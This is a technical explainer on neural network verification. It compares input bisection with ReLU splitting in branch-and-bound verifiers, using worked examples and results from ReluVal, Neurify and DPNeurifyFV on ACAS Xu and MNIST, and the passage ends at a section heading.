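# Combining input splitting with neuron splitting in neural network verifiers

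## Two ways to divide a verification problem

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a claim about a trained network holds for every input in some region. A typical claim is that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, or that an image classifier keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly. A region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points, so testing can't check them all, and a network that passes every test can still fail on an input nobody tried.

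A verifier has to approximate to reason about a whole region of inputs at once, and its first approximation is often too coarse to settle the claim. It then divides the problem and tries again on the parts. It can split the input region into smaller regions, or it can fix how a single neuron behaves in each part. Both methods give valid proofs, but they affect the approximation differently, and which one needs fewer parts depends on the network and the claim.

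### What a verifier has to prove

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the task as proving an implication: if an input x is in a set X, then the network's output f(x) is in a set Y. This implication is the property to be verified. For robustness, X contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε, and Y contains the outputs in which the correct label scores highest. Such an X is called a box because each input value has a lower and an upper limit. A verifier is sound if it reports a proof only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a genuine counterexample.

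To reduce a property of the form c·y > b, where y is the network's outputs, to one number, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, append a last layer that computes c·y − b. The property holds exactly when the smallest value of this new output over the box, called the margin, is positive. If the margin is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

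Finding the smallest value would be easy if the network were linear, but its activation functions make it nonlinear. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns a number z, its pre-activation, into max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive, so it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, so it outputs zero. Once every ReLU's case is known, the network becomes a single linear formula. But N ReLUs allow up to 2^N combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so researchers do not expect to find a method that is fast on all of them.

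In practice, many ReLUs do not need to be split. The verifier first computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each pre-activation, most simply by pushing the input limits through the network layer by layer. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is active on the whole box, and if u is at most zero, it is inactive on the whole box. In both cases the ReLU is called stable. Only the unstable ReLUs, whose computed range contains both positive and negative values, are candidates for splitting.

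For an unstable ReLU with output a, the verifier replaces the bent curve a = max(0, z) by three straight-line conditions:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), hence the name triangle relaxation. Bunel and colleagues credit it to Planet, a verifier that Rüdiger Ehlers published in 2017. Every pair (z, a) that the real ReLU can produce lies inside the triangle, so any bound computed from it is safe. The triangle also contains pairs that the ReLU cannot produce, which makes the bounds loose. The gap is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the upper line allows −ul/(u − l).

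### The loop

When the relaxed bound fails to prove the property, the verifier enters a loop called branch and bound. It keeps a list of open subproblems, starting with only the original problem. At each step, it takes a subproblem off the list and bounds the output on it. If the bound proves the property there, that subproblem is finished. If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, the run ends with a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the subproblem and puts the parts back on the list. Once the list is empty, the property is proved, because the parts of each split together cover the subproblem they came from. This is easy to check for a split on a ReLU because, as *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out, the two cases cover every possible value of the ReLU's input.

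Most modern verifiers have this form, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026). They differ in how they compute bounds, which subproblem they take next, and how they split. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes two families of splits. An input split divides the box, typically by halving the range of one input. A neuron split restricts a neuron's pre-activation z. For a ReLU, the natural place to cut is zero, and the resulting split into one subproblem with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0 is called a ReLU split.

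### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to verify by hand shows both at work. Let x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and let

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The property is y ≤ 2.5. It is true because y has a maximum of 2, which it reaches everywhere on the edge x1 = 1. The verifier is not given this maximum, so it has to find a proof.

Let z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Over the full box, both range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable, and the upper line for each is 2(z + 2)/4, or z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2, which simplifies to y ≤ x1 + 2 because z1 + z2 = 2·x1. This bound reaches 3, which is too loose to prove the property.

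Suppose the verifier now splits the input x1 and keeps halving any box whose bound still exceeds 2.5. In each box, z1 and z2 happen to have the same range.

| Range of x1 | Range of z1 and of z2 | Bound on y | Largest value of the bound | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | x1 + 2 | 3 | no |
| [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] | (2·x1 + 4)/3 | 4/3 | yes |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | (4·x1 + 4)/3 | 8/3 | no |
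| [0, 0.5] | [−1, 1.5] | 1.2·x1 + 1.2 | 1.8 | yes |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.5, 2] | 1.6·x1 + 0.8 | 2.4 | yes |

Three boxes are enough: [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Both ReLUs are still unstable in all three, but the triangles have shrunk enough for the proof to succeed. At the corner (1, 1), for instance, z2 is 0, where the upper line is furthest above the ReLU. That gap, −ul/(u − l), is 1 on the full box, 2/3 on [0, 1] and 0.4 on [0.5, 1], which accounts for all of the difference between the bounds 3, 8/3 and 2.4 and the true maximum. The choice of input to split also matters. If the verifier had halved x2 first, both halves would have had a bound of 8/3 and neither would have been verified without further splitting.

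Now start again from the full box and split the first ReLU instead.

If the first ReLU is inactive, its output is zero and only the second ReLU is left. The bound is then z2/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this case is finished. If the first ReLU is active, its output is exactly z1, and the bound becomes z1 + z2/2 + 1, or 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. At the corner (1, 1) this is still 3. The split does not help in this case because z1 equals 2 at that corner, where the first ReLU's upper line already touched the true curve, so all of the error there came from the second ReLU.

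So the verifier also splits the second ReLU in the case where the first is active. If the second is inactive, y = x1 + x2, and if it is active, y = 2·x1. Both are at most 2, so three cases are enough for the proof.

Each method ends with three subproblems after computing five bounds. The ReLU cases all give a bound of exactly 2, the true maximum, while the worst box gives 2.4, so the three ReLU cases are enough to prove y ≤ 2 but these three boxes are not.

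### What each split leaves behind

After an input split, the verifier has the same kind of problem over a smaller box. A linear formula is easy to bound over a box by setting each input to its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The smaller box also narrows the ranges of neurons throughout the network, as it did for both z1 and z2 in the table. Bunel and colleagues count this among the main advantages of input splitting, since a ReLU split may not narrow any ranges in the layers before the chosen neuron. But each input split may narrow the ranges only slightly, and it need not make any particular neuron stable.

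By contrast, a ReLU split removes one neuron's relaxation error entirely but may leave the other neurons' errors unchanged. The resulting region is also no longer a box. In the example, the case z1 ≥ 0 means x1 + x2 ≥ 0, a diagonal cut that keeps a triangular half of the square. A linear program can use this inequality, though doing so takes extra time. Most current tools rely on bound propagation, a faster technique that passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. In its plain form, bound propagation treats each neuron separately and cannot use the inequality, as Akinwande and colleagues explain.

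The example got away with ignoring this. In each case the bound reached its peak at a point that satisfied the extra inequalities anyway. In larger networks that kind of luck is not to be counted on, and a method called β-CROWN, published in 2021, brings the inequality back in by means of a multiplier. Suppose L(x) is an upper bound on the output and the case under study is z ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0 the term −βz is then at least zero, so L(x) − βz is also a valid upper bound in this case, and its largest value over the whole box is safe to use. The verifier tunes β to make that value as small as possible. With β = 0 it is back at the plain bound, so a well-chosen β can only help. (Another option is to shrink the box itself to fit the cut: when both of the example's ReLUs are active, x1 cannot be negative.)

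Neuron cases can also contradict one another, which never happens when input boxes are halved. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a toy network with output −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies in [−1, 1] and x2 in [0, 1], and ask whether the output can fall to −0.5 or below. If the first ReLU is inactive, then x1 ≤ 0. Since x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 as well, so the second ReLU also outputs zero. The network's output is then 0, which is above −0.5, so that branch is closed after one split. A subproblem with the first ReLU inactive and the second strictly active would contain no inputs, and a verifier that did not detect this would waste effort on it.

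Swisa and Katz built the example to show that the order of splits matters. Splitting the second ReLU first closes neither branch. On the side where x1 ≥ x2, x1 cannot be negative, so the first ReLU is active. On the side where x1 ≤ x2, the first ReLU can still be active or inactive, so the search must continue. It would end with a counterexample, such as the input (0.3, 0.7), which gives −0.6. The good split is on a neuron that depends only on x1, so it makes the same cut as halving the range of x1. Input splits and neuron splits coincide when a neuron's boundary runs parallel to a side of the box. This is rare in real networks, where a neuron usually combines many inputs.

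### Five inputs and 784 inputs

Two sizes of problem recur in the experiments on splitting. The small one is ACAS Xu, a set of prototype networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues made it a standard test when they used it to evaluate Reluplex, their verifier. The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory that certified avionics hardware would need. An array of 45 networks replaced the table in under 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of two discretised quantities, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory. The remaining five quantities are each network's inputs:

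- the distance to the intruding aircraft
- the angle at which it lies
- its heading
- the speed of the aircraft carrying the system
- the speed of the intruder

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the network recommends the option with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all.

Reluplex splits a ReLU only when it cannot otherwise make progress. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties. For 42 networks, they proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder ahead, such as when it is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. Another property, about distant and slower intruders, took more than 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four others. Yet the deepest chain of nested splits, averaged over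 the networks tested for each property, never exceeded 69, so most of the 300 ReLUs in each network were settled without being split.

ACAS Xu is still in use. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list it as a scored benchmark with 186 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit.

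The larger example is an image classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 inputs, and in a robustness property all of them can vary at once. Halving every input range once produces 2^5, or 32, boxes for an ACAS Xu network, but 2^784 for an MNIST classifier, a number with 237 digits. No verifier would attempt to check that many boxes, and halving only one input range has little effect. If a first-layer neuron weights all its inputs equally and their ranges are equal, halving one of them narrows the neuron's range by a tenth when there are five inputs, but by only about 0.06 per cent when there are 784.

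*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives the usual argument for splitting ReLUs in image networks, which is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, while ReLU splitting scales better. The number of ReLU cases can also grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs, so the argument favours ReLU splits only where a few well-chosen neurons account for most of the error.

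## ReluVal and Neurify: from halving inputs to splitting ReLUs

A team at Columbia University built two verifiers within a year that split in different ways. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents ReluVal, which splits only by halving inputs. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) presents its successor, Neurify, which mostly splits ReLUs. Neurify was much faster, but the team had also changed how the verifier computes its bounds. On small networks, that change may explain more of the gain than the switch to splitting ReLUs.

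### Symbolic intervals

Reluplex and similar verifiers rely on a constraint solver, which limits their speed. ReluVal instead uses interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound. This is fast, and the bounds always contain the true value, but it ignores which numbers depend on the same input.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs, x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second, so the output appears to range over [0, 22] and the proof fails. An output of 22 would require x and y to take their largest values in the first neuron and their smallest in the second at the same time.

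ReluVal's remedy is to carry formulas through the network in place of numbers. Each neuron gets a lower and an upper formula in terms of the inputs, and the pair is a symbolic interval. In the example both neurons are positive on the whole box, so their formulas pass through the ReLUs unchanged. Subtracting them gives x + 2y, which ranges over [6, 16]. That range is exact, and the property holds. (Plain interval arithmetic can also get there with one split: halving the range of y brings the output down to [2, 20].)

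A stable ReLU passes its formulas on or outputs zero. No single linear formula describes an unstable one, so ReluVal resorts to what Wang and colleagues call concretization. It sets the neuron's lower bound to zero and its upper bound to a constant, the largest value that the upper formula takes on the box. Later layers no longer know how that neuron's output depends on the inputs. (If the upper formula happens to be positive on the whole box, ReluVal keeps it.)

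The poster by Wang, Pei and colleagues for *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* contains a network just big enough to show the cost. Its inputs x and y both lie in [0, 1]. Neuron A has pre-activation 2x − 3y, neuron B has x + 4y, and the output is

f = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y).

The property f ≤ 5.5 is true, because the maximum of f is 5, at the corner (1, 1). B's pre-activation ranges over [0, 5], so B is active. A's ranges over [−3, 2], so A is unstable, and concretization replaces its output with the fixed range [0, 2]. The bound becomes f ≤ 2 + x + 4y, which reaches 7 at (1, 1) because it allows A to output 2 there, although A actually outputs zero.

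### Choosing the input to halve

When the bound doesn't prove the property, ReluVal looks for a counterexample by running the real network on a sample point, by default the middle of the input box. If that point satisfies the property, ReluVal splits the range of one input in half.

ReluVal chooses which input to halve by estimating how strongly each one influences the output. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when it is active and 0 when it is inactive, so an unstable ReLU gets the slope range [0, 1]. Passing these ranges backwards through the network gives a range for the gradient of the output with respect to each input. ReluVal multiplies the largest absolute value in each gradient range by the width of that input's range, then halves the input with the highest product.

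In the poster's network, the gradient with respect to x lies in 1 + 2·[0, 1], or [1, 3], and the gradient with respect to y lies in 4 − 3·[0, 1], or [1, 4]. Both input ranges have width 1, so x scores 3 and y scores 4, and ReluVal halves y. For y in [0.5, 1], A's pre-activation is at most 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 + 5, which equals the permitted 5.5. For y in [0, 0.5], the bound is 2 + 3, or 5, so two boxes are enough. Halving x would have left the bound at 7 for x in [0.5, 1], because A can still output 2 there.

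ReluVal can also use the same gradient ranges to avoid some splits. If the gradient with respect to an input never changes sign on the box, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases, so its extreme values lie at the ends of the input's range. ReluVal can then replace the range with its two endpoints instead of splitting it. In the example, both gradients are always positive, so f is largest at (1, 1). Running the network once at that point gives 5, which proves the property without any split.

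Wang and colleagues measured what each part contributes. Compared with naive interval arithmetic, symbolic intervals cut the average depth of the tree of splits by up to 49 per cent and the running time by up to 99.99 per cent. Time can fall much more than depth because the number of boxes can double with every level. A tree of depth 20 can have about a million boxes at the bottom, compared with about a thousand for a tree of depth 10. Using gradient and width to choose which input to split, instead of following a fixed order, reduced the average depth by about 11 per cent and the time by up to 96 per cent. The monotonicity shortcut barely changed the depth but cut the time by 17 per cent.

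### ReluVal's results

On ACAS Xu, ReluVal settled all fifteen properties that Wang and colleagues tried, ten from the Reluplex experiments and five new ones. They reported an average speed-up of 200 times over Reluplex, but it varied widely between properties. One property took both tools more than 30 hours, while another took Reluplex 43 minutes and ReluVal a tenth of a second. ReluVal needed about four hours to check the property about distant, slower intruders on all 45 networks, and Reluplex had not finished after five days.

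Some of this advantage comes from parallel hardware. The boxes are independent, so ReluVal can check many at once, whereas Wang and colleagues describe solvers like the one in Reluplex as hard to parallelise. ReluVal also rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which keeps rounding errors from invalidating a proof. Reluplex lacked this safeguard, and Wang and colleagues left two networks out of one comparison because rounding had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples.

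A later comparison shows where halving boxes has an advantage. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) presents a method that computes the exact set of outputs a network can produce. The method failed to beat ReluVal on the property about distant intruders because that property's large box contains many linear pieces, all of which the method must compute before it can check the property. If its bound is good enough, ReluVal can discard a box without knowing which pieces are in it.

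The MNIST results were far weaker. Wang and colleagues tested an image classifier with two hidden layers of 512 neurons on 1,000 images. ReluVal proved 956 images safe when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by up to 1. It proved 721 safe when the limit was 2, and the share fell quickly towards zero as the limit rose to 5. With 784 inputs of similar width, halving even the best-chosen input removed very little of the error.

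### Neurify's tighter lines

Neurify's first change has nothing to do with splitting. Where ReluVal replaces an unstable ReLU by a constant range, Neurify keeps a formula on each side, a technique that Wang and colleagues call symbolic linear relaxation. If a neuron's pre-activation has an exact formula z with range [l, u], the output lies between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

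The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line replaces the triangle's two lower edges with a single line through the origin, so only one lower formula is passed to the next layer. This line allows negative outputs, which a ReLU can't produce, but Wang and colleagues prove that no other single line has a smaller maximum error. The maximum error is −ul/(u − l) for both the upper and lower lines, while concretization can be wrong by as much as u.

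In deeper layers, Neurify no longer has an exact formula for z, only a lower and an upper one. It computes a separate range for each, say [l_low, u_low] and [l_up, u_up], and relaxes each with its own range:

- the lower formula E_low becomes u_low/(u_low − l_low) · E_low
- the upper formula E_up becomes u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (E_up − l_up)

This is tighter than using one range wide enough to cover both.

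For neuron A on the poster, l = −3 and u = 2, so the upper line is 0.4·(2x − 3y + 3). Adding B's formula gives f ≤ 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2, which has a maximum of 5.8. This bound is tighter than ReluVal's 7 but still too loose to prove the property.

The difference is substantial on larger networks. Wang and colleagues report that the new relaxation removes on average about 60 per cent more of the error than symbolic intervals do. On three fully connected MNIST networks, it produced output ranges about half as wide as those from naive interval arithmetic. These tighter bounds help whether the verifier splits inputs or ReLUs.

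### Directed constraint refinement

The second change is the new way of splitting, which Wang and colleagues call directed constraint refinement. When the first bound fails to prove the property, Neurify proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the unstable ReLUs and ranks them by the gradient of the output with respect to each one's pre-activation. The neuron with the largest gradient comes first.
2. It splits that neuron at zero.
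3. For each case it calls a linear solver. The solver looks for an input that lies in the box, satisfies the case's condition on the neuron and violates the property according to the relaxed formulas.
4. If the solver finds no such input in either case, the property is proved. If it does find one, Neurify runs the real network on it. A real violation ends the search.
5. If the violation is an artefact of the relaxation, Neurify moves on to the next neuron.

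On the poster's network, the relaxed bound of 5.8 occurs at (1, 1). The real network outputs 5 there, so this is not a real violation, and Neurify splits the network's only unstable neuron, A. If A is active, the output is 3x + y, and the solver confirms that it never exceeds 5.5 where 2x − 3y > 0. If A is inactive, the output is x + 4y, which is at most 5, so the property holds in both cases. Halving the range of y with Neurify's relaxation also proves the property, with bounds of about 5.3 and 4.1, so the example doesn't favour ReLU splits over bisection.

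These splits are most useful with a solver, which can use the diagonal cut 2x − 3y > 0 that plain bound propagation ignores, but each case then needs a solver call. Neurify also uses the solver to find counterexamples. ReluVal tests the middle of a box, whereas Neurify tests a point where the solver finds that the relaxed network breaks the property. If the relaxation is fairly tight, the real network is likely to break it there too.

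Ranking neurons by gradient takes little computation, but Bunel and colleagues later criticised it. Researchers are still looking for better rules. In 2025 Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a rule for choosing splits. On the original ACAS Xu properties, the learned rule solved more instances in less time than the hand-written rules they compared it with. On a second set of properties, which tested robustness, it had the best average time but needed slightly more steps than one of the hand-written rules.

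### Twenty times faster, but why?

Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on ACAS Xu, but the average of their fifteen speed-ups for individual properties is about 16, and the median is about 10. The speed-ups range from 0.80 to 44.98 times. Neurify was slower on the property with the 0.80 ratio, but this hardly matters because both tools finished it in about a tenth of a second. The total running time fell from about 49 hours to a little over five, a factor of nine. One difficult property accounts for 85 per cent of Neurify's total, and on that property the speed-up was only 7.

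None of these figures isolates the effect of splitting ReLUs. Isolating it on ACAS Xu would require comparing the full Neurify with a version of ReluVal that uses Neurify's relaxation. The paper makes this comparison for MNIST but not for ACAS Xu, so its ACAS Xu results can't show that splitting ReLUs works better than bisecting the five inputs.

Neurify may not have split ReLUs on ACAS Xu at all. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020), which compares Neurify with the authors' own verifier, Marabou, says that on ACAS Xu Neurify repeatedly partitions the input region and samples random points for counterexamples, and that it uses solvers on individual ReLUs only for other networks. If the 2018 experiments ran the same way, ReluVal and Neurify both bisected inputs, and the 20-fold speed-up came from better bounds and a better implementation.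 But Wang and colleagues' appendix plots the depth of the refinement tree for 37 ACAS Xu cases and describes each level as one step of directed constraint refinement. Perhaps the released program differed from the one used for the paper, or perhaps Wang and colleagues used the term loosely for any kind of split.

Wu and colleagues also tested Neurify independently, running four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks (180 instances) with eight processor cores and one hour for each instance. Neurify proved 133 instances in a total of 24 minutes, more than any version of Marabou and in a small fraction of the time. But it found only 39 counterexamples, while every parallel version of Marabou found 45. Wu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to luck, as random samples can easily miss a small violating region.

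### The MNIST ablation

The evidence that ReLU splits help is much stronger for image networks. Wang and colleagues first compared Neurify with ReluVal on three fully connected MNIST classifiers, giving each tool 20 minutes per image. ReluVal always timed out when each pixel could change by 5 or more, while Neurify still settled many cases.

They then separated the two changes on the same three networks, with 100 images and ten minutes for each, and let pixels change by between 1 and 10. Their three systems were:

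- the original ReluVal, with symbolic intervals and bisection
- ReluVal with the new relaxation, still with bisection
- Neurify, with the new relaxation and ReLU splits

The better relaxation alone settled 15 per cent more cases on average, but with bisection it still usually timed out when the permitted change was large. Wang and colleagues credit the ReLU splits with up to 65 per cent more cases on average. This figure is ambiguous because they describe it as additional but measure it against ReluVal, so it may include the 15 per cent from the relaxation. It is also unclear what "up to" means for an average. Even if the 65 per cent includes the 15, ReLU splits account for more of the improvement than the relaxation does.

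A settled case can be either a proof or a counterexample, and the 65 per cent figure combines the two. They can be separated in Wang and colleagues' results for a larger, convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. For 100 images, they counted the cases settled by the new relaxation alone and those settled by the relaxation together with ReLU splits.

| Permitted change per pixel | Settled by relaxation alone | Settled with ReLU splits | Of these, proved safe | Of these, counterexamples |
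|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 94 | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 82 | 95 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 42 | 88 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |

At a change of 5, ReLU splits more than doubled the number of settled images, almost all of which were settled by proof. At changes of 10 or more, they produced one proof and 84 counterexamples, so the solver was useful there mainly for proposing good candidate counterexamples. ReLU splits therefore moderately extended what Neurify could prove, from changes of about 4 to about 5. Past that point, too many neurons were unstable. The baseline does no splitting, so this comparison shows that ReLU splits are better than no splitting on this network. Only the ablation on the smaller networks compares them with bisection.

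Splitting ReLUs also lets Neurify handle networks with too many inputs to bisect. Drebin is a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors, and the networks trained on it take 545,334 input features. Wang and colleagues checked whether adding permissions to a malicious app could make it pass as harmless. Neurify settled 479 of 500 cases on the smallest of three networks, which has 100 ReLUs, and 324 of 500 on the largest, which has 400.

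In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the running time grew exponentially with the depth of the refinement tree. Wu and colleagues may have seen the same effect when they tested Neurify. Across their whole test set, which also included deeper image networks, Neurify solved some problems very quickly but very few after the first 25 minutes. They suggest that it splits too readily, so the number of parts and solver calls grows very large before it finishes the harder problems.

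### Where Neurify kept bisection

Neurify still used bisection in some tests. One of its test networks, DAVE, steers a car from images with 30,000 input values and has more than 10,000 ReLUs. Wang and colleagues checked whether DAVE's steering angle would stay within 30 degrees of the original when the image changed. Neurify split ReLUs when every input value could vary independently, but used bisection when the whole image became brighter or darker or its contrast changed.

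The reason is that a brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel. The image still has 30,000 values, but only one number is free, and halving its range narrows the range of every pixel at once. Contrast works the same way, with one factor that multiplies every pixel. Bisection therefore gets harder as more quantities can vary independently, and there can be far fewer of these than there are inputs.

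Neurify proved all ten images safe under brightness changes of up to 10, but found a violation for all ten when every value could change independently by up to 10. This difference reflects the difficulty of the properties more than the splits, since independent changes include every uniform brightness change of the same size and many others.

### DPNeurifyFV: back to inputs

Four years later, *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) described DPNeurifyFV, a descendant of Neurify for networks with few inputs. It splits only inputs, not ReLUs, and relies on better bounds and a better choice of which input to split. "FV" stands for fresh variables and "DP" for DeepPoly, the source of its linear lower bound for unstable ReLUs. That bound is either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller area of error.

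Fresh variables address a form of the dependency problem that symbolic intervals leave unsolved. Each neuron's bounds are formulas in the inputs, so x can't take its largest and smallest values at once within one formula. But the analysis can still use the upper bound of a neuron in the middle of the network in one place and its lower bound in another. If two later neurons compute neuron A's output plus 3 and A's output plus 2, and the network subtracts the second from the first, the result is always 1. But Neurify's two lines for A are 1.2 apart, so using the upper line in the first neuron and the lower line in the second gives an upper bound of 2.2.

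When the verifier uses a fresh variable, v, for A's output, it stores A's two formulas and passes on v. The subtraction becomes (v + 3) − (v + 2), v cancels, and the bound is exactly 1. If v remains at the end, the verifier replaces it with whichever stored formula keeps the bound safe, depending on the sign of v's coefficient.

Kern and colleagues took the idea of fresh variables from NeuroDiff, a 2020 tool for comparing two networks, and found that adding more can make the bounds worse. Once v replaces A's formula, the x and y in that formula can no longer cancel against x and y elsewhere. NeuroDiff introduces its variables as early in the network as possible, and as the number of variables grew, the bounds on an ACAS Xu network first improved and then became much worse. DPNeurifyFV therefore limits the share of neurons in each layer that get fresh variables, giving priority to the unstable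 neurons with the widest ranges. In the main experiments, the limits were half of each layer's neurons, excluding those that are always inactive, and 20 variables in total.

The new rule for choosing an input starts from an objection to ReluVal's. An input can have a strong influence on the output and yet cause none of the error. If it reaches the output only through stable neurons, for instance, the bound already treats it exactly and halving it gains nothing. Kern and colleagues instead measure how much a split would tighten the unstable neurons inside the network. For an input x_i with width w_i, the score is

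s(x_i) = Σ_j ½ · w_i · (|l_ij| + |u_ij|),

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons, and l_ij and u_ij are the coefficients of x_i in neuron j's lower and upper formulas. The input with the highest score is the one to halve. The rule still uses an input split, but it picks the split for its effect on neurons. On the poster's network, where A is the only unstable neuron, x scores 2 and y scores 3, so the rule agrees with ReluVal's.

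DPNeurifyFV also replaces the solver that Neurify uses to look for counterexamples with a method that takes less computation. It already sets each input to one end of its range to compute the largest value of the output's upper formula, so it runs the real network on that point to check whether it is a counterexample.

Kern and colleagues tested it on the four ACAS Xu properties and 45 networks that Wu and colleagues had used, with one thread and a limit of 60 seconds per instance. It solved 178 of the 180 instances in 53 seconds total. ZoPE, which always halves the widest input, solved 176 in 206 seconds. nnenum, which splits on ReLUs and had scored highest on ACAS Xu in the 2021 competition, solved 175 in 1,048 seconds. The three tools differ in more than how they split, so the gap to nnenum doesn't measure the value of input splitting. The ablation is more informative because it changes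 one part at a time.

| Version of DPNeurifyFV | Solved, of 180 | Total time on solved instances |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 178 | 53 s |
| Tests the middle of the box for counterexamples | 178 | 66 s |
| Places fresh variables by NeuroDiff's rule | 178 | 76 s |
| Without the new rule for choosing an input | 177 | 346 s |
| Without fresh variables | 169 | 1,391 s |

The largest single gain again came from tighter bounds, obtained here by using fresh variables. But choosing which input to split also gave a more than sixfold improvement, even with only five inputs to choose from.

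Comparing Neurify with DPNeurifyFV in Wu and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of the progress between 2018 and 2022. Both tools proved 133 of the 180 instances, which took Neurify 24 minutes on eight cores and DPNeurifyFV 40 seconds on one. DPNeurifyFV also found 45 counterexamples, compared with Neurify's 39. The machines were different, and the times reflect the software of their day. Still, if Wu and colleagues are right about how Neurify treats ACAS Xu, both tools were halving inputs, so an improvement of this size was possible without splitting any ReLUs.

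Two instances remained unsolved after 60 seconds, and more time might not settle every such case. Kern and colleagues state that DPNeurifyFV is not a complete verifier for ReLU networks, even though its bounds tighten quickly when there are few inputs.

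## When each kind of splitting is sure to finish

Giving a verifier more time helps only if its bounds keep improving until they decide the property. Liu and colleagues separate two requirements that people often combine under the word "complete". They call a verifier complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a false violation, and terminating if it always stops after a finite number of steps. A verifier that bisects inputs may run forever if the number of splits is unlimited, and may stop without an answer if it is limited, as it is in ReluVal.

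### The error after bisection

Wang and colleagues prove that ReluVal's bisection converges, using plain interval arithmetic for the proof. Let F(X) be the output range that interval arithmetic computes on a box X, and let w stand for width, which for a box means the width of its widest side. The proof needs a constant L such that

w(F(X)) ≤ L · w(X)

for every box X inside the original one. This is a Lipschitz condition, and it can be checked layer by layer. A ReLU never widens a range, so its constant is 1. A linear layer widens ranges by at most the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron. Multiplying these constants gives a valid L for the whole network. In the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), each layer contributes a factor of 2, so L = 4.

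Now cut each input range into N equal pieces. On each small box, the computed range has width at most L·w(X)/N, and it contains at least one value that the network really produces. It can therefore overshoot the true output range by at most L·w(X)/N at either end. Counting both ends, the total error is at most

2L · w(X)/N.

The error falls in proportion to 1/N, so finitely many cuts can bring it below any chosen positive value, though not necessarily to zero. The same holds for ReluVal's symbolic intervals, because they always lie inside the plain ones. Linear relaxations also improve as boxes shrink, because the gap −ul/(u − l) is never more than a quarter of the neuron's range, u − l.

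The number of boxes needed depends on the margin, m. A property usually concerns only one end of the output range, so a proof is certain once L·w(X)/N is smaller than m, that is, once N exceeds L·w(X)/m. With d inputs, N pieces per input make N^d boxes. The formula printed in the ReluVal paper takes the union of only N of them, which lie along a diagonal, but covering the whole region takes all N^d. Halving the margin doubles the required N and so multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d. L can also be large because it is a product over layers. If each of the seven linear layers in an ACAS Xu network contributed a factor of 10, L would be ten million.

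All of this assumes that every input range keeps shrinking. A rule that always halved the same input would leave w(X) unchanged. ReluVal's rule avoids this by scoring each input as its gradient multiplied by its width, so repeatedly halving one input lowers its score until another input scores higher.

### The error after every ReLU split

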